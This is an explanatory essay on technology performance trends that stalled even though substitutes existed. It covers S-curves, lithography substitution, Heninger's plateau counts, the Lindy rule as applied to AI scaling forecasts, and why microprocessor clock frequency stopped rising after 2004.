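# Technology performance trends that stalled despite available substitutes

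## How successive technologies can keep a performance trend straight

A technology performance trend is the record, over years or decades, of how well a kind of machine does its job. Engineers plot it using a single quantity, the performance measure, such as a processor's clock speed in gigahertz or an airliner's speed in kilometres per hour. Many performance measures have grown by a roughly constant percentage a year for a long time, and forecasters often extend the line. Sceptics object that every technology has a limit. The common reply is that the limit applies to one technology and not to the trend, because a substitute, a different technology that can raise the same measure past the old one's limit, can take over. When vacuum tubes could shrink no further, transistors replaced them and computers kept getting faster, so another substitute will presumably turn up next time.

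A performance trend can continue if a new technology takes over when the current one reaches its limits, but sometimes the replacement comes late or not at all. Growth slowed in four measures even though engineers knew of substitutes: microprocessor clock frequency (the number of basic time steps a processor takes per second), single-thread performance (how fast a processor runs one sequence of instructions), airliner cruise speed, and the density of data on hard disks. AI forecasts often extend a steady trend and expect a new method to take over when the current one runs out. The record of other technologies is evidence about how far to rely on that expectation.

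### Straight lines and S-curves

An exponential trend multiplies by the same factor in every equal period of time. A measure that grows 26% a year doubles in about three years and rises tenfold in ten. On ordinary axes, such a trend looks flat at first and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic plot, where equal steps up the vertical axis represent multiplication by the same factor, it is a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. Performance at time $t$ is $Q(t) = Q_0 e^{k(t-t_0)}$, where $Q_0$ is the value at the starting date $t_0$ and $k$ is a growth rate that varies by technology. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites eleven earlier studies that support this pattern. The most famous example is Moore's Law, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals.

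A single technology pushed towards its limit follows a different path, the S-curve. Progress is slow while engineers are still learning how the thing works, then fast, and then slow again as each further gain costs more effort. The standard formula is the logistic curve,

$$P(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-k(t-t_m)}},$$

where $K$ is the ceiling and $t_m$ is the date at which performance reaches half of it. The yearly growth rate at any moment is $k(1 - P/K)$. While $P$ is small next to $K$ this is almost exactly $k$, so the early part of an S-curve and a true exponential look the same. Take a technology that starts out growing 26% a year. When it has reached a tenth of its ceiling, it lies only 10% below the exponential that never bends, and the halfway point is less than ten years off.

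This makes the ceiling very hard to estimate from early data. Doubling $K$ and moving the halfway date three years later leaves the early curve unchanged, and a ceiling a thousand times as high requires a shift of only thirty years. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) reports that S-curves fitted to past data tend to forecast badly unless the data already run from before the bend to after it. Optimists therefore can't treat a straight record as proof that the ceiling is far away, and sceptics can't work out when it will be reached just from believing that one must exist.

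Stacked S-curves are a series of S-curves in which each starts as the last levels off. On a logarithmic plot they form a staircase with rounded steps. If the steps are small and evenly spaced, the overall trend looks like a straight line.

### The arithmetic of arrivals

Suppose each new technology raises the ceiling by a factor $r$, and a new one arrives every $T$ years. After $n$ arrivals the measure has multiplied by $r^n$ in $nT$ years, so its average growth rate is

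$$g = \frac{n \ln r}{nT} = \frac{\ln r}{T}.$$

With $r = 10$ and $T = 10$, this gives 0.23, which compounds to about 26% a year. If the next technology takes twenty years to arrive instead of ten, growth averages about 12% a year. If none arrives, growth stops once the old technology reaches its ceiling.

A weak successor slows growth just as a late one does. A technology that arrives on schedule after ten years but raises the ceiling only 3.2-fold also gives 12% annual growth. A single delay leaves performance permanently below the original trend, even if every later technology arrives on schedule. Over fifty years, five tenfold steps multiply the measure by 100,000. If one slips by ten years, only four fit in. Average annual growth then falls only from 26% to 20%, but the measure ends at a tenth of the level projected from the original trend.

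A performance trend stays straight only if new technologies arrive at about the right time and bring gains of about the right size, and the shape of an S-curve doesn't guarantee that they will. Critics of trend extrapolation point out that even if progress is a series of S-curves, we can't infer from this whether the flat stretches between them will last two years or fifty.

Defenders of extrapolation argue that the obstacles to a trend are concrete and easy to list, while most of the ways around them haven't been thought of yet. A forecaster who reasons from the known sources of progress will therefore tend to predict a stall too early, and should give some weight to the trend continuing. This argument is a reasonable correction for a real bias, and it doesn't assume that new technologies arrive regularly as a law of nature. How much weight continuation deserves depends on how often similar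 trends have continued.

A stall is a lasting fall in a trend's growth rate, to zero or to a small fraction of its earlier value. The fall must be lasting because growth normally pauses between one technology and the next. Such a pause counts as a stall only if it continues well past the date when the next improvement was due. A stall can still end if a substitute arrives late.

### Kurzweil's strong version

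In Partisan Review's *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil argued that computing would keep growing after transistors could shrink no further. He accepted the general view that transistors would reach this limit in ten to twenty years, when their key features were a few atoms wide. He said that every "paradigm", his word for a basic technical approach, follows an S-curve, but that there were "at least twenty paradigms waiting to take over from Moore's Law". Nobody could be sure which would win, but he said that one would "invariably" be suited to keeping growth going.

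Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers built since 1900. They spanned five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The trend showed no visible halt when one technology replaced another. By his reckoning, speed per thousand dollars doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

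That record is striking, but it includes only four transitions between five technologies, all on one measure. That measure, speed per dollar, is also unusually broad. Kurzweil preferred it to transistor size because it reflects many kinds of innovation, including better processor design and parallel processing. Such a broad measure can keep rising while a narrower one, such as clock frequency, stays flat.

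Kurzweil attributes the steadiness to feedback, since better computers help engineers design the next ones. In the simplest version of his model, computing power $V$ is proportional to knowledge $W$ of how to build computers, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to $V$. So $dW/dt$ is proportional to $W$, which gives exponential growth. But the model contains no ceilings and no successor technologies, so it cannot be used to predict when a successor will arrive. It assumes that growth stays smooth even when one technology levels off and another has to take over. Kurzweil based his further claim, that innovation always fills this gap in time, on the historical record.

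### What could bring a successor on time

Money is the most obvious candidate for what keeps the trend straight. Companies that see their product's S-curve flattening have an incentive to move to a younger technology that is still on the steep part of its own curve, a practice known in computing as technology jumping. A 1992 model by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shows how such incentives can regulate the pace of replacement. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025) explains that, in this model, a company with the best product earns monopoly profits until a rival surpasses it. The longer a company can expect to stay on top, the stronger its incentive to invest in research, but more research shortens the wait for the next innovation. The balance between these two effects determines how quickly products are replaced.

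This mechanism can keep $T$ from drifting upwards, but only while there are better technologies left to find. In the model, research always leads to a better device, but in practice spending can speed up the search without guaranteeing that a better device is physically possible. Funding can also run out. The cost of a chip factory has doubled roughly every four years, and chipmakers could pay for each generation only because their market kept growing too.

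Whole economies can grow steadily despite constant upheaval. Income per person in Sweden and the United Kingdom has grown by around 1.5% a year for two centuries, according to the Nobel Prize account, while in the United States more than a tenth of companies close every year. But an improvement in anything can raise national income. If aircraft stop getting faster, better medicines still add to national income, but they don't raise cruise speed. Innovation hasn't always produced steady growth either, since inventions as important as the printing press left long-run growth almost unchanged before the Industrial Revolution.

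Averaging across components may also keep a trend steady. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009) models a technology as a set of components whose costs fall as designers improve them. The total cost falls steadily when it is spread evenly over many components, and irregularly when a few components dominate. The result concerns costs, but the same reasoning plausibly applies to performance. A delay in one source of improvement would then disrupt the trend less when many other sources contribute than when that source dominates.

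The best direct evidence on timing comes from lithography, the process by which chipmakers print circuits. A machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive material called resist. The smallest feature it can print is

$$\text{resolution} = k_1 \frac{\lambda}{NA},$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light, $NA$ (the numerical aperture) rises with the size of the lens, and $k_1$ depends on the mask and the resist. That makes three levers. Adner and Kapoor (2016), in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, followed all ten generations of machines that came to market between 1972 and 2009. Every one printed finer features than its predecessor from the day of its first sale, and customers wanted finer features throughout. If a better substitute were enough, all ten should have taken over promptly. Four did, in three years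 on average. Three were slow, including one that needed seven years and one that needed eleven, and the other three never took over at all.

In the eleven-year case, machines using 248-nanometre light were delayed because they needed a new resist chemistry, which took years to develop. Before they were ready, engineers got the older 365-nanometre machines to print features of 350 nanometres instead of 500, mainly by improving the mask. This 1.43-fold gain nearly matched the 1.47-fold gain from switching wavelength with the other two factors held fixed.

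Moore's Law stayed on course even when a successor technology was late. Under the industry's 1991 roadmap, the 248-nanometre generation would reach its limit in 1996, at features of 250 nanometres, and a 193-nanometre generation would launch that year. The new generation was delayed, and Adner and Kapoor recount that companies moved research money back to the older machines, which were printing 130-nanometre features by 2001. The industry had a target date and worked to meet it with whatever technology was available. This was possible only because the old technology could still be improved. Adner and Kapoor warn that an industry may stagnate when the new technology is delayed and the old one has little room for improvement.

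### Three grades of "available"

The lithography record also shows that a substitute can be "available" in three senses. Researchers may have shown it in a laboratory, it may be in a product that someone can buy, or it may be competitive at scale. Competitive at scale means that manufacturers can make it in volume, at a price and with a reliability that lead the main buyers to choose it over the old technology. In the arithmetic above, a technology counts as an arrival only when it is competitive at scale.

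Kurzweil named carbon nanotubes as his favourite successor to flat silicon chips. His evidence, as printed in Partisan Review, was that they were "working in laboratories", which puts them at the first grade. X-ray lithography reached the second. Toolmakers sold machines from 1978, but the masks and resists that customers also needed were not good enough, and a different technology overtook X-ray lithography. The distance to the third grade is easy to underestimate because the old technology keeps improving. A newcomer has to beat the version that will exist when the newcomer is ready, after several more years of refinement.

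Energy technologies give some idea of how wide the last gap, between going on sale and real use, can be. The International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Innovation Gaps* sets out an eleven-step scale for rating technologies. An early prototype is at step 4, a commercially available product is at step 9, and the last two steps are integration at scale and predictable growth. The IEA's *Energy innovation has a commercialisation problem* (2026) reports that about 40% of designs not yet on the market have moved up at least one step since 2020, compared with only 20% of technologies already on sale in 2020. Around 115 of the 640 entries in the IEA's guide are for sale but not in real use, and almost 80 of those had reached the market more than five years earlier.

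These figures probably overstate the problem for a typical performance measure, because many of the stranded technologies cut emissions, which buyers often don't pay for. Chipmakers, by contrast, were eager for finer lithography, and the entire industry planned for the next step. Yet three of the ten lithography generations failed to take over, even with a superior machine.

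## How often performance trends have stalled

One way to judge whether a performance trend will soon stall is to see how often older trends have stalled. AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about how AI will develop, has examined eleven of them. In its *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger counts 23 periods of progress, which lasted 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, in which progress stopped or slowed markedly for an average of 21 years. That makes roughly 460 years of progress and 380 years of plateau, so these technologies spent about 45% of the time on plateaus.

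| Performance measure | Data | Plateaus: start and length |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel efficiency of farm tractors (average) | 1920–1970 | 1940, 30 years |
| Pulling force of locomotives (average) | 1904–1967 | 1955, 10 years |
| Efficiency of steam power plants (average) | 1920–1970 | 1933, 5 years; 1943, 5 years; 1960, 10 years |
| Altitude reached by a person (record) | 1920–2023 | 1935, 16 years; 1970, 53 years |
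| Land speed (record) | 1898–1997 | 1909, 12 years; 1939, 24 years; 1970, 27 years |
| Height of structures (record) | 1950–2020 | 1963, 46 years |
| Superconducting temperature (record) | 1910–2020 | 1988, 27 years |
| Particle accelerator energy (record) | 1930–2010 | 1935, 5 years; 1960, 20 years (slower growth, no halt) |
| Intensity of artificial light (record) | 1936–2010 | 1943, 17 years; 1976, 19 years |
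| Optical fibre, data rate times distance (record) | 1975–2000 | 1985, 5 years |
| Bridge span (record) | 1900–2020 | 1937, 45 years |

Four of these plateaus lasted only five years, which is too short to call a stall because it may be just the normal gap between one technology and the next. But half lasted 19 years or longer. At least three (tractors, steam plants and altitude) were still going when the data ended, so the true average length is probably above 21 years.

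### How some of the plateaus ended

Heninger's 24-year plateau in the land speed record begins in 1939, the year the first jet aircraft flew, so jet engines existed for almost all of it. Jet-propelled vehicles didn't appear until the early 1960s, when record-breaking cars had been gaining about 1.8 miles per hour a year. After that the record rose by 164 miles per hour a year, according to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), but by 1970 it had entered another plateau, which lasted 27 years. Lasers had a similar effect on light intensity. They raised the record ten-billion-fold in 16 years, and then it didn't change for 19.

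Superconductors are a more complicated case because their progress stalled and then resumed. These materials carry electric current without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The highest such temperature known was about 4 kelvin (four degrees above absolute zero) in 1911 and still under 30 K in 1986. According to AI Impacts, theory at the time apparently put the upper limit at 30 K. A new class of ceramics then raised the record above 80 K and, within seven years, above 130 K. The plateau that followed ended in 2015, when hydrogen sulfide superconducted at 203 K under a pressure of two million atmospheres, as reported in Physics Today's *Hydrogen sulfide sets high-temperature superconducting record* (2015). *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K in Ternary La-Sc-H System at High-pressure Conditions* (2025) reported superconductivity at 298 K, or about 25 °C.

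Whether the trend resumed depends on the performance measure. If any pressure is allowed, it resumed strongly. At ordinary pressure, where superconductors would be most useful, the 1993 record stood for about three decades. Researchers have since reached 151 K, a much smaller gain than those at high pressure, by squeezing a ceramic and then releasing the pressure in a way that preserves its altered state.

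The record for the longest bridge span plateaued and then rose sharply without engineers switching from suspension bridges to another design. The Golden Gate Bridge took the record to 1,280 metres in 1937. Over the next 44 years it rose by only 10%, to 1,410 metres, and then in 1998 Japan's Akashi Kaikyo Bridge reached 1,991 metres. All the record-holders since 1929 have been suspension bridges.

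### How far to trust the count

Heninger looked for visible changes in the plotted data and did no statistical analysis. Another reader could easily have drawn the boundaries elsewhere. For example, he starts the superconductor plateau in 1988, although the record was still rising in 1993. Science News' 2015 *Year in review* described a two-decade hiatus, while he counts 27 years. He counts a single plateau for bridges, yet the Akashi Kaikyo record stood from 1998 until 2022, longer than his average plateau.

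The choice of series is a bigger problem. Three come from a 1981 book on technological innovation, and the other eight come from AI Impacts' earlier search for sudden jumps in progress. For that search, AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, and 20 of the 38 it examined had at least one jump worth ten years of earlier progress. It included bridges, for example, because someone had suggested them as an example of such a trend, according to its *Historic trends in bridge span length*. Trends that advance in leaps tend to have flat stretches between them, so the sample probably overstates how common plateaus are.

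Those same eight series are also records, which can only rise or stay flat. A flat record may mean that engineers have hit a limit, or just that nobody has paid for another attempt. The use of records can't explain every plateau, because the three series that track averages had five between them. Heninger lists physical limits as a possible cause, but also falling fuel prices, regulation and the Second World War, which pulled researchers onto other work.

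I would be a mistake to read the 45% as the chance that a technology picked at random is stuck.

 The count does establish that trends can pause for decades and that many such pauses eventually end.

### Steps and waits

Marketing researchers have studied a broader set of products with more formal methods. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) covers 25 technologies in six markets, with 804 years of data in total. It builds on a smaller 2005 study by two members of the team, Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis. The 2012 paper compares smooth curves, including the exponential and three kinds of S-curve, with a model called Step And Wait, in which a technology's performance stays flat for a time and then jumps. The length of the wait and the size of the jump both vary.

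The Step And Wait model predicted performance better than smooth curves did. Neither Moore's Law nor Kryder's Law, its counterpart for hard disks, held for every technology, even within a single market. If technologies usually advance in steps separated by waits, a few flat years are weak evidence of a stall, and a forecaster first needs to know how long the waits normally last.

Technologies with long waits also tended to take large steps. A large $T$ therefore often comes with a large $r$, and a trend built from rare steps needn't grow more slowly than one built from frequent small ones. Sood and colleagues also found that more competing technologies meant smaller steps and longer waits, which gives less reason for the confidence Kurzweil drew from the number of technologies waiting to replace the silicon chip. One explanation they offer is that rivals divide up a limited supply of money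 and researchers. But their finding concerns each technology's own progress, and the best performance on the market could still rise faster when there are more contenders.

### Calling the end too early

Forecasters also make the opposite mistake of predicting slowdowns that don't happen. The blogger Scott Alexander collected examples in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), whose title refers to S-curves. In countries with falling birth rates, the United Nations repeatedly projected that the decline would soon slow, but it continued at the same pace. Year after year, the IEA's *World Energy Outlook* projected that new solar installations would level off, but they kept growing.

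Both organisations were right that the trend had to bend eventually, because birth rates can't fall below zero. Alexander thinks South Korea's birth rate may have flattened in 2025. But both organisations wrongly predicted that the trend would bend immediately, and they repeated the mistake in their next forecasts.

Alexander picked these cases because the forecasts failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often such forecasts fail. Neither is a performance measure. Solar installations, for example, depend on prices and policy as well as the quality of the panels. Still, the IEA made its error despite knowing the energy industry well. Alexander accepts that trends do end, and gives the flight speed record as an example.

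### The Lindy rule

Alexander says the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what produces it. For a trend one knows nothing about, he proposes assuming it will continue for about as long as it has already lasted, a rule known as Lindy's Law.

The philosopher Toby Ord sets out the mathematics. In the version that matches Alexander's rule, Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, gives something that has lasted $t$ years a probability of $t/(t+s)$ of lasting at least $s$ more. The chance that it ends within those $s$ years is therefore

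$$P = 1 - \frac{t}{t+s} = \frac{s}{t+s}.$$

Setting $s$ equal to $t$ gives one half, so the trend has an even chance of lasting as long again, and its median remaining life equals its present age. Alexander writes "on average", but the mean under this formula is infinite, because it is dominated by the small chance that the trend lasts extremely long.

Alexander dates the scaling of AI from 2019, which made the trend seven years old when he wrote. The chance that it ends within two more years is then $2/(7+2)$, or 22%. He also says that AI has been improving dramatically since at least 2017, which would make the trend nine years old and lower the chance to 18%.

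One argument for the rule assumes that we are probably not observing the trend at a special moment. If the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the trend's lifetime, there is a 50% chance that we are still in the first half. Applying the same reasoning to other fractions gives the whole formula. Ord gives another derivation, in which a trend has a fixed but unknown chance of ending each year. Each year the trend survives is evidence that this chance is low, so its expected remaining life grows even though the chance itself stays the same.

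### Clock frequency as a test

By 2004, microprocessor clock frequency had been rising for about 33 years. Under the rule, it had a $2/(33+2)$ chance of stalling within two years, or roughly 6%, and an even chance of rising until 2037. It stalled almost immediately, because faster chips would have run too hot.

A 6% forecast should come true about six times in a hundred, so this case is weaker evidence against the rule than it looks. We also know about this case because the trend stalled, and the rule will do badly on any long-lived trend if we apply it just before the trend ends. In 1980, when clock frequency had been rising for nine years, the rule would have given even odds of a stall by 1989, but growth continued until 2004. Ord shows that if someone repeats the estimate throughout a thing's life, half the estimates will be too short and half too long, whatever kind of thing it is. The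 rule is well calibrated in that sense, though every estimate can still be far off.

A fair test needs many cases, chosen without regard to their age. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who devised the argument from unspecial moments, ran two such tests. He predicted with 95% confidence that each of 44 plays running in New York would stay open for another 1/39 to 39 times its current age. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within the predicted range. His predictions also held for about 94% of 313 world leaders. But the ranges are so wide that these results are only weak evidence for the method. For a seven-year-old trend, it predicts that the trend will last between about two months and 273 years more.

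Heninger's counts offer a rough alternative. Progress in his series stopped 18 times in about 460 years, or about once every 26 years. If age made no difference, any growing trend would have a 7% or 8% chance of stalling in the next two years. This is close to the Lindy figure for clock frequency in 2004, but the Lindy figure for AI scaling is about three times as high, so the rule isn't biased towards optimism when the trend is young. The gap may be even wider, since Heninger's sample probably contains too many plateaus.

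The physicist Carlton Caves raises a more basic objection in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008). He argues that the unspecial-moment reasoning works only while we don't know the thing's age. Once we do, the forecast must rest on our beliefs about how long such things last, and the Lindy formula is appropriate only if we can identify no natural time scale. To make the point, he listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and offered Gott a bet, at two-to-one odds, on each of the six that were over ten years old. Caves would win $1,000 if the dog died before reaching twice its age at the time. Gott declined, and by 2008 all six dogs were dead.

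Caves adds that it is easy to find relevant time scales for most human creations, and that a forecaster can usually learn more by observing a creation's condition than from its age. Chip engineers in 2004, for example, could measure how much heat their processors gave off.

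## Why microprocessor clock frequency nearly stopped rising

Intel released the 4004, the first single-chip microprocessor, in November 1971. It ran at up to 740 kilohertz. By the end of 2004, Intel's fastest desktop chip, a Pentium 4, ran at 3.8 gigahertz, about 5,100 times as fast. That is an average increase of 30% a year, although the pace varied. Intel's clock frequencies levelled off in the mid-1980s and then almost doubled every two years in the 1990s, according to *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (2001) by Patrick Gelsinger, then a senior engineer at Intel.

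Over the next twenty years the top speed rose only 1.6-fold, or about 2.5% a year. The Core i9-14900KS, which Intel advertised in 2024 as a record-breaker, peaks at 6.2 GHz. More recent chips have lower peaks. Club386's *Intel announces its "fastest gaming desktop processors ever"* (2026) lists 5.7 GHz for Intel's top desktop model of 2024 and 5.5 GHz for the one it launched in 2026. The next generation, due in February 2027, will also reach 5.5 GHz if the leak reported in Haslam's *7 new Intel Nova Lake-S Core Ultra 4000-series CPUs detailed* (2026) is right. If clock speeds had continued to grow 30% a year after 2004, they would be above 1,000 GHz in 2026.

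Even the 1.6-fold gain overstates the improvement, because it compares the Pentium 4's normal speed of 3.8 GHz with a 6.2 GHz peak that a modern chip reaches only when conditions allow. Danowitz and colleagues (2012) note in *CPU DB* that chips often use their peak frequency only when their other cores (the separate processors on the same chip) are idle.

### Faster gates and shorter cycles

A processor consists mostly of logic gates, small circuits that take in electrical signals and produce a new one. Each gate takes a short time to switch, called the gate delay. Engineers usually measure this delay on an inverter, the most common gate, driving four copies of itself. They call the result FO4, for "fanout of four", and use it as a unit of time.

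In every clock cycle, signals pass through a chain of gates, and the next cycle can't begin until the slowest chain has finished. If that chain takes $N$ gate delays and each delay lasts $t_g$, the highest possible clock frequency is

$$f = \frac{1}{N\,t_g}.$$

If a clock cycle contains 20 gate delays of 20 picoseconds each, it takes 400 picoseconds, and the chip can run at 2.5 GHz. Engineers can raise the frequency by making the gates switch faster, mainly by shrinking the transistors, or by putting fewer gate delays in each cycle.

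Designers shorten the cycle mainly by pipelining. They divide the work on each instruction into stages, like the stations of an assembly line, so that each stage needs only a short chain of gates. Intel's 80386 processor of 1985 had two stages, while the Pentium 4 eventually had more than thirty.

Danowitz and colleagues built a database of 790 processors from 17 manufacturers to measure how much each factor contributed to the rise in clock frequency. They found that if clocks had risen only as fast as gate speed, the chips of 2012 would have run at around 500 MHz. The rest of the increase came from fewer gate delays per cycle. A cycle lasted 60 to 90 gate delays at the end of the 1980s and only 12 to 25 by 2003–2004, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011).

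The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, a plan that chipmakers and their suppliers drew up together, attributed a gain of about 1.4 times per generation of chipmaking to faster transistors and the same gain to fewer gates per clock cycle, which together doubled the clock frequency. Gelsinger gave more of the credit to the transistors, attributing a 50-fold rise over a decade to a gain of about 13-fold from process technology and fourfold from design. By either estimate, a substantial part of the growth came from reducing the number of gates per cycle, which had a limit because a cycle has to leave time for at least a few gates to switch.

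TU Wien's *CPU clock speed*, a list by the computer scientist Anton Ertl, gives the final speed that each design reached on each generation of process technology. These are the figures for two families of Intel chips:

| Process generation | Pentium Pro to Pentium III | Pentium 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 nm | 150 MHz | – |
| 350 nm | 300 MHz | – |
| 250 nm | 600 MHz | – |
| 180 nm | 1,100 MHz | 2,000 MHz |
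| 130 nm | 1,400 MHz | 3,466 MHz |
| 90 nm | – | 3,800 MHz |
| 65 nm | – | 3,800 MHz |

In the 180-nanometre row, both families used the same generation of transistors, but the Pentium 4's design let it reach almost twice the frequency. The stall appears in the bottom rows, where moving from 130 to 90 nanometres raised the Pentium 4's clock by only 10% and moving to 65 nanometres didn't raise it at all.

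### How shrinking kept power constant

Danowitz and colleagues found that logic gates kept getting faster after 2000. But running a chip at a higher clock frequency also makes it hotter, and by 2004 the heat had become too hard to remove.

Whenever a gate switches, it charges or discharges the wires and transistors connected to it, and this takes energy proportional to $CV^2$. Here $C$ is the capacitance, a measure of how much charge the gate has to move for each volt, and $V$ is the supply voltage. If a gate switches in a fraction $\alpha$ of clock cycles, its power is

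$$P = \alpha C V^2 f.$$

The power per gate multiplied by the number of gates per unit area gives the power density, which determines how much heat the cooling system must remove from each square millimetre.

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor and lower its voltage by the same factor. The result is now known as Dennard scaling. In a typical generation, the dimensions fall to 0.7 times their old value. Each transistor then takes up half the area, so twice as many fit. Capacitance also falls to 0.7 times its old value, because the wires are shorter, and voltage falls to 0.7 times by design. Gates switch about 1.4 times as fast, and engineers can raise the clock to match. Power density therefore changes by a factor of

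$$\underbrace{2}_{\text{gates}} \times \underbrace{0.7}_{C} \times \underbrace{0.7^2}_{V^2} \times \underbrace{1.4}_{f} \approx 1.$$

The result differs from 1 only because of rounding. The National Research Council's *The New Global Ecosystem in Advanced Computing* (2012) sets out the exact factors term by term, and their product is exactly 1. Chipmakers could double the number of transistors and run them 40% faster with no increase in heat. In *The Future of Microprocessors* (2011), Borkar and Chien call this "almost too good to be true".

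The voltage does most of the work, because it enters as a square. Suppose engineers shrink everything else but leave the voltage alone. The factor becomes

$$2 \times 0.7 \times 1 \times 1.4 \approx 2,$$

so power density doubles every generation. After five generations the same area of chip would give off 32 times as much heat.

If designers double the clock each generation by combining faster transistors with fewer logic steps per cycle, power density rises by a factor of about 1.4 even when the voltage falls as Dennard prescribed. Voltage didn't always fall that fast. Chipmakers kept it at 5 volts until the mid-1990s, largely so that their chips would work with existing equipment. Danowitz and colleagues estimate that after that it fell only with roughly the square root of feature size.

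These departures added up. Between the 80386 and the Pentium 4, Danowitz and colleagues calculate, features became 16 times smaller, voltage fell fourfold and frequency rose 200-fold. There were $16^2$ times as many transistors per unit area, each with a sixteenth of the capacitance, so power density should have risen by

$$16^2 \times \frac{1}{16} \times \frac{1}{4^2} \times 200 = 200.$$

The actual increase was about 32-fold. Engineers avoided the rest with techniques such as clock gating, which stops the clock signal to idle circuits. But the savings from these techniques had stopped growing by the time of the study.

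The National Research Council put the limit for air cooling at about 130 watts per chip. The roadmap's 2007 edition attributed a similar limit, about 120 watts, to reliability and the cost of packaging and cooling. Better cooling could raise the limit somewhat, but not enough to keep up with a power density that doubled every generation.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor is a switch that conducts when the voltage on its control terminal exceeds its threshold voltage. Its speed depends roughly on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold, so lowering the supply voltage slows the transistor unless the designer also lowers the threshold.

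But a transistor never switches off completely. Some electrons always have enough thermal energy to cross the barrier that is meant to stop them, and lowering the threshold lowers the barrier. The resulting leakage current grows about tenfold for each 100 millivolts (mV) cut from the threshold voltage $V_{th}$:

$$I_{\text{leak}} \propto 10^{-V_{th}/100\ \text{mV}}.$$

Two generations of Dennard scaling cut the threshold voltage from 400 to 200 mV, which multiplies leakage by about 100. While thresholds were high, leakage was so small that engineers could ignore it. By about 2004 it was a substantial part of a chip's power consumption.

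Making transistors smaller doesn't help, because the spread of electron energies depends on temperature. Physicists express it as the thermal voltage $kT/q$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, $T$ the absolute temperature and $q$ the charge of an electron. At room temperature it is about 26 mV, however small the transistor. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues (2005), in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, identify this as the fundamental reason why Dennard scaling ended. (CMOS is the type of circuit that nearly all modern processors use.)

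Designers could still make chips faster by using more energy, but each further gain in speed took more energy than the last. Horowitz and colleagues calculated the best combinations of supply and threshold voltage for an inverter on a 90-nanometre process. The best threshold was 321 mV with a 0.55-volt supply and 182 mV with a 1-volt supply. A further small gain in speed took about 60 times as much energy at 1 volt as at 0.55 volts. They also point out that designers were deliberately accepting high leakage, because total power was lowest when leakage power was about 30% of switching power. Raising the threshold to reduce leakage further would have wasted more energy than it saved.

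Supply voltages settled at about 1 volt and were still there in 2010. That year, *Why we need to reinvent the transistor* (Physics Today) reported an argument by Thomas Theis and Paul Solomon that only a device with different switching physics could decisively lower them.

Electrons also leaked through the layer of insulation beneath the control terminal, which had become only a few atoms thick. After about a decade of work, engineers replaced the insulator with hafnium-based materials, which could be thicker without weakening the transistor. Intel began selling chips with the new insulator in 2007, but Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) dates the end of clock frequency growth to that same year. The new insulator helped Moore's Law by allowing transistors to keep shrinking, but it didn't address thermal voltage, so it couldn't restart the growth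 in clock frequency.

### Why cycles couldn't get much shorter

Every pipeline stage ends in a storage circuit that holds its result until the next cycle. This circuit takes up two or three gate delays however little work the stage does. Suppose an instruction needs 270 gate delays of logic and each stage has an overhead of three. Ten stages with 27 gate delays of logic each give a cycle of 30. To double the clock frequency, designers must cut the cycle to 15, which leaves 12 for logic and requires 23 stages. To triple it, they must cut the cycle to 10, which leaves seven for logic and requires 39 stages. No number of stages can bring the cycle down to three, and according to the roadmap, a circuit can't generate clean clock pulses less than six to eight gate delays apart.

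In 2003–2004, the shortest clock cycles were already down to 12 gate delays. Even at the absolute limit, cutting the number of gate delays per cycle further could have doubled clock frequency only once more. At the historical rate of a 1.4-fold gain per generation, this improvement would have run out in about two generations.

Energy use made even those two generations unattractive. A pipeline with more stages draws more power because it has more storage circuits, all switching at a higher frequency. The National Research Council compares the Pentium 4 with Intel's 486 processor of 1989, adjusting for the difference in transistors. On that basis, the Pentium 4 is about six times as fast but draws 23 times as much power, so it uses about four times as much energy per instruction. Borkar and Chien found that, of the main design techniques of the period, very deep pipelining had the worst effect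 on energy efficiency and gave the smallest performance gain for the extra area and power.

Faster clocks were also becoming less useful. Gelsinger noted that the time to fetch data from main memory had hardly changed while clock frequencies rose 50-fold. During each fetch, a processor could now have executed hundreds of instructions, up from a few.

Faster gates and shorter cycles stopped delivering gains within a few years of each other because both depended on the chip's capacity to get rid of heat. Shorter cycles had always raised power density, but chipmakers could tolerate this as long as the voltage was falling. Once it stopped falling, faster gates alone used up the power budget, so chipmakers could not use shorter cycles to sustain the trend.

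### The Pentium 4 and its cancelled successor

Intel relied on raising clock frequency more heavily than any other company. It launched the Pentium 4 in late 2000 at 1.5 GHz, and within about four years the design reached 3.8 GHz. Intel pursued higher frequencies partly because buyers compared computers by their gigahertz. According to the National Research Council, the main alternative, getting a processor to carry out more instructions at the same time, was also difficult and increasingly inefficient.

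In 2004 Intel moved the Pentium 4 to a 90-nanometre process and gave it a pipeline of more than thirty stages. Smaller transistors and shorter stages should both have raised the clock frequency, but the new version peaked at 3.8 GHz, up from 3.47 GHz for the previous one. Another doubling would have taken it to almost 7 GHz.

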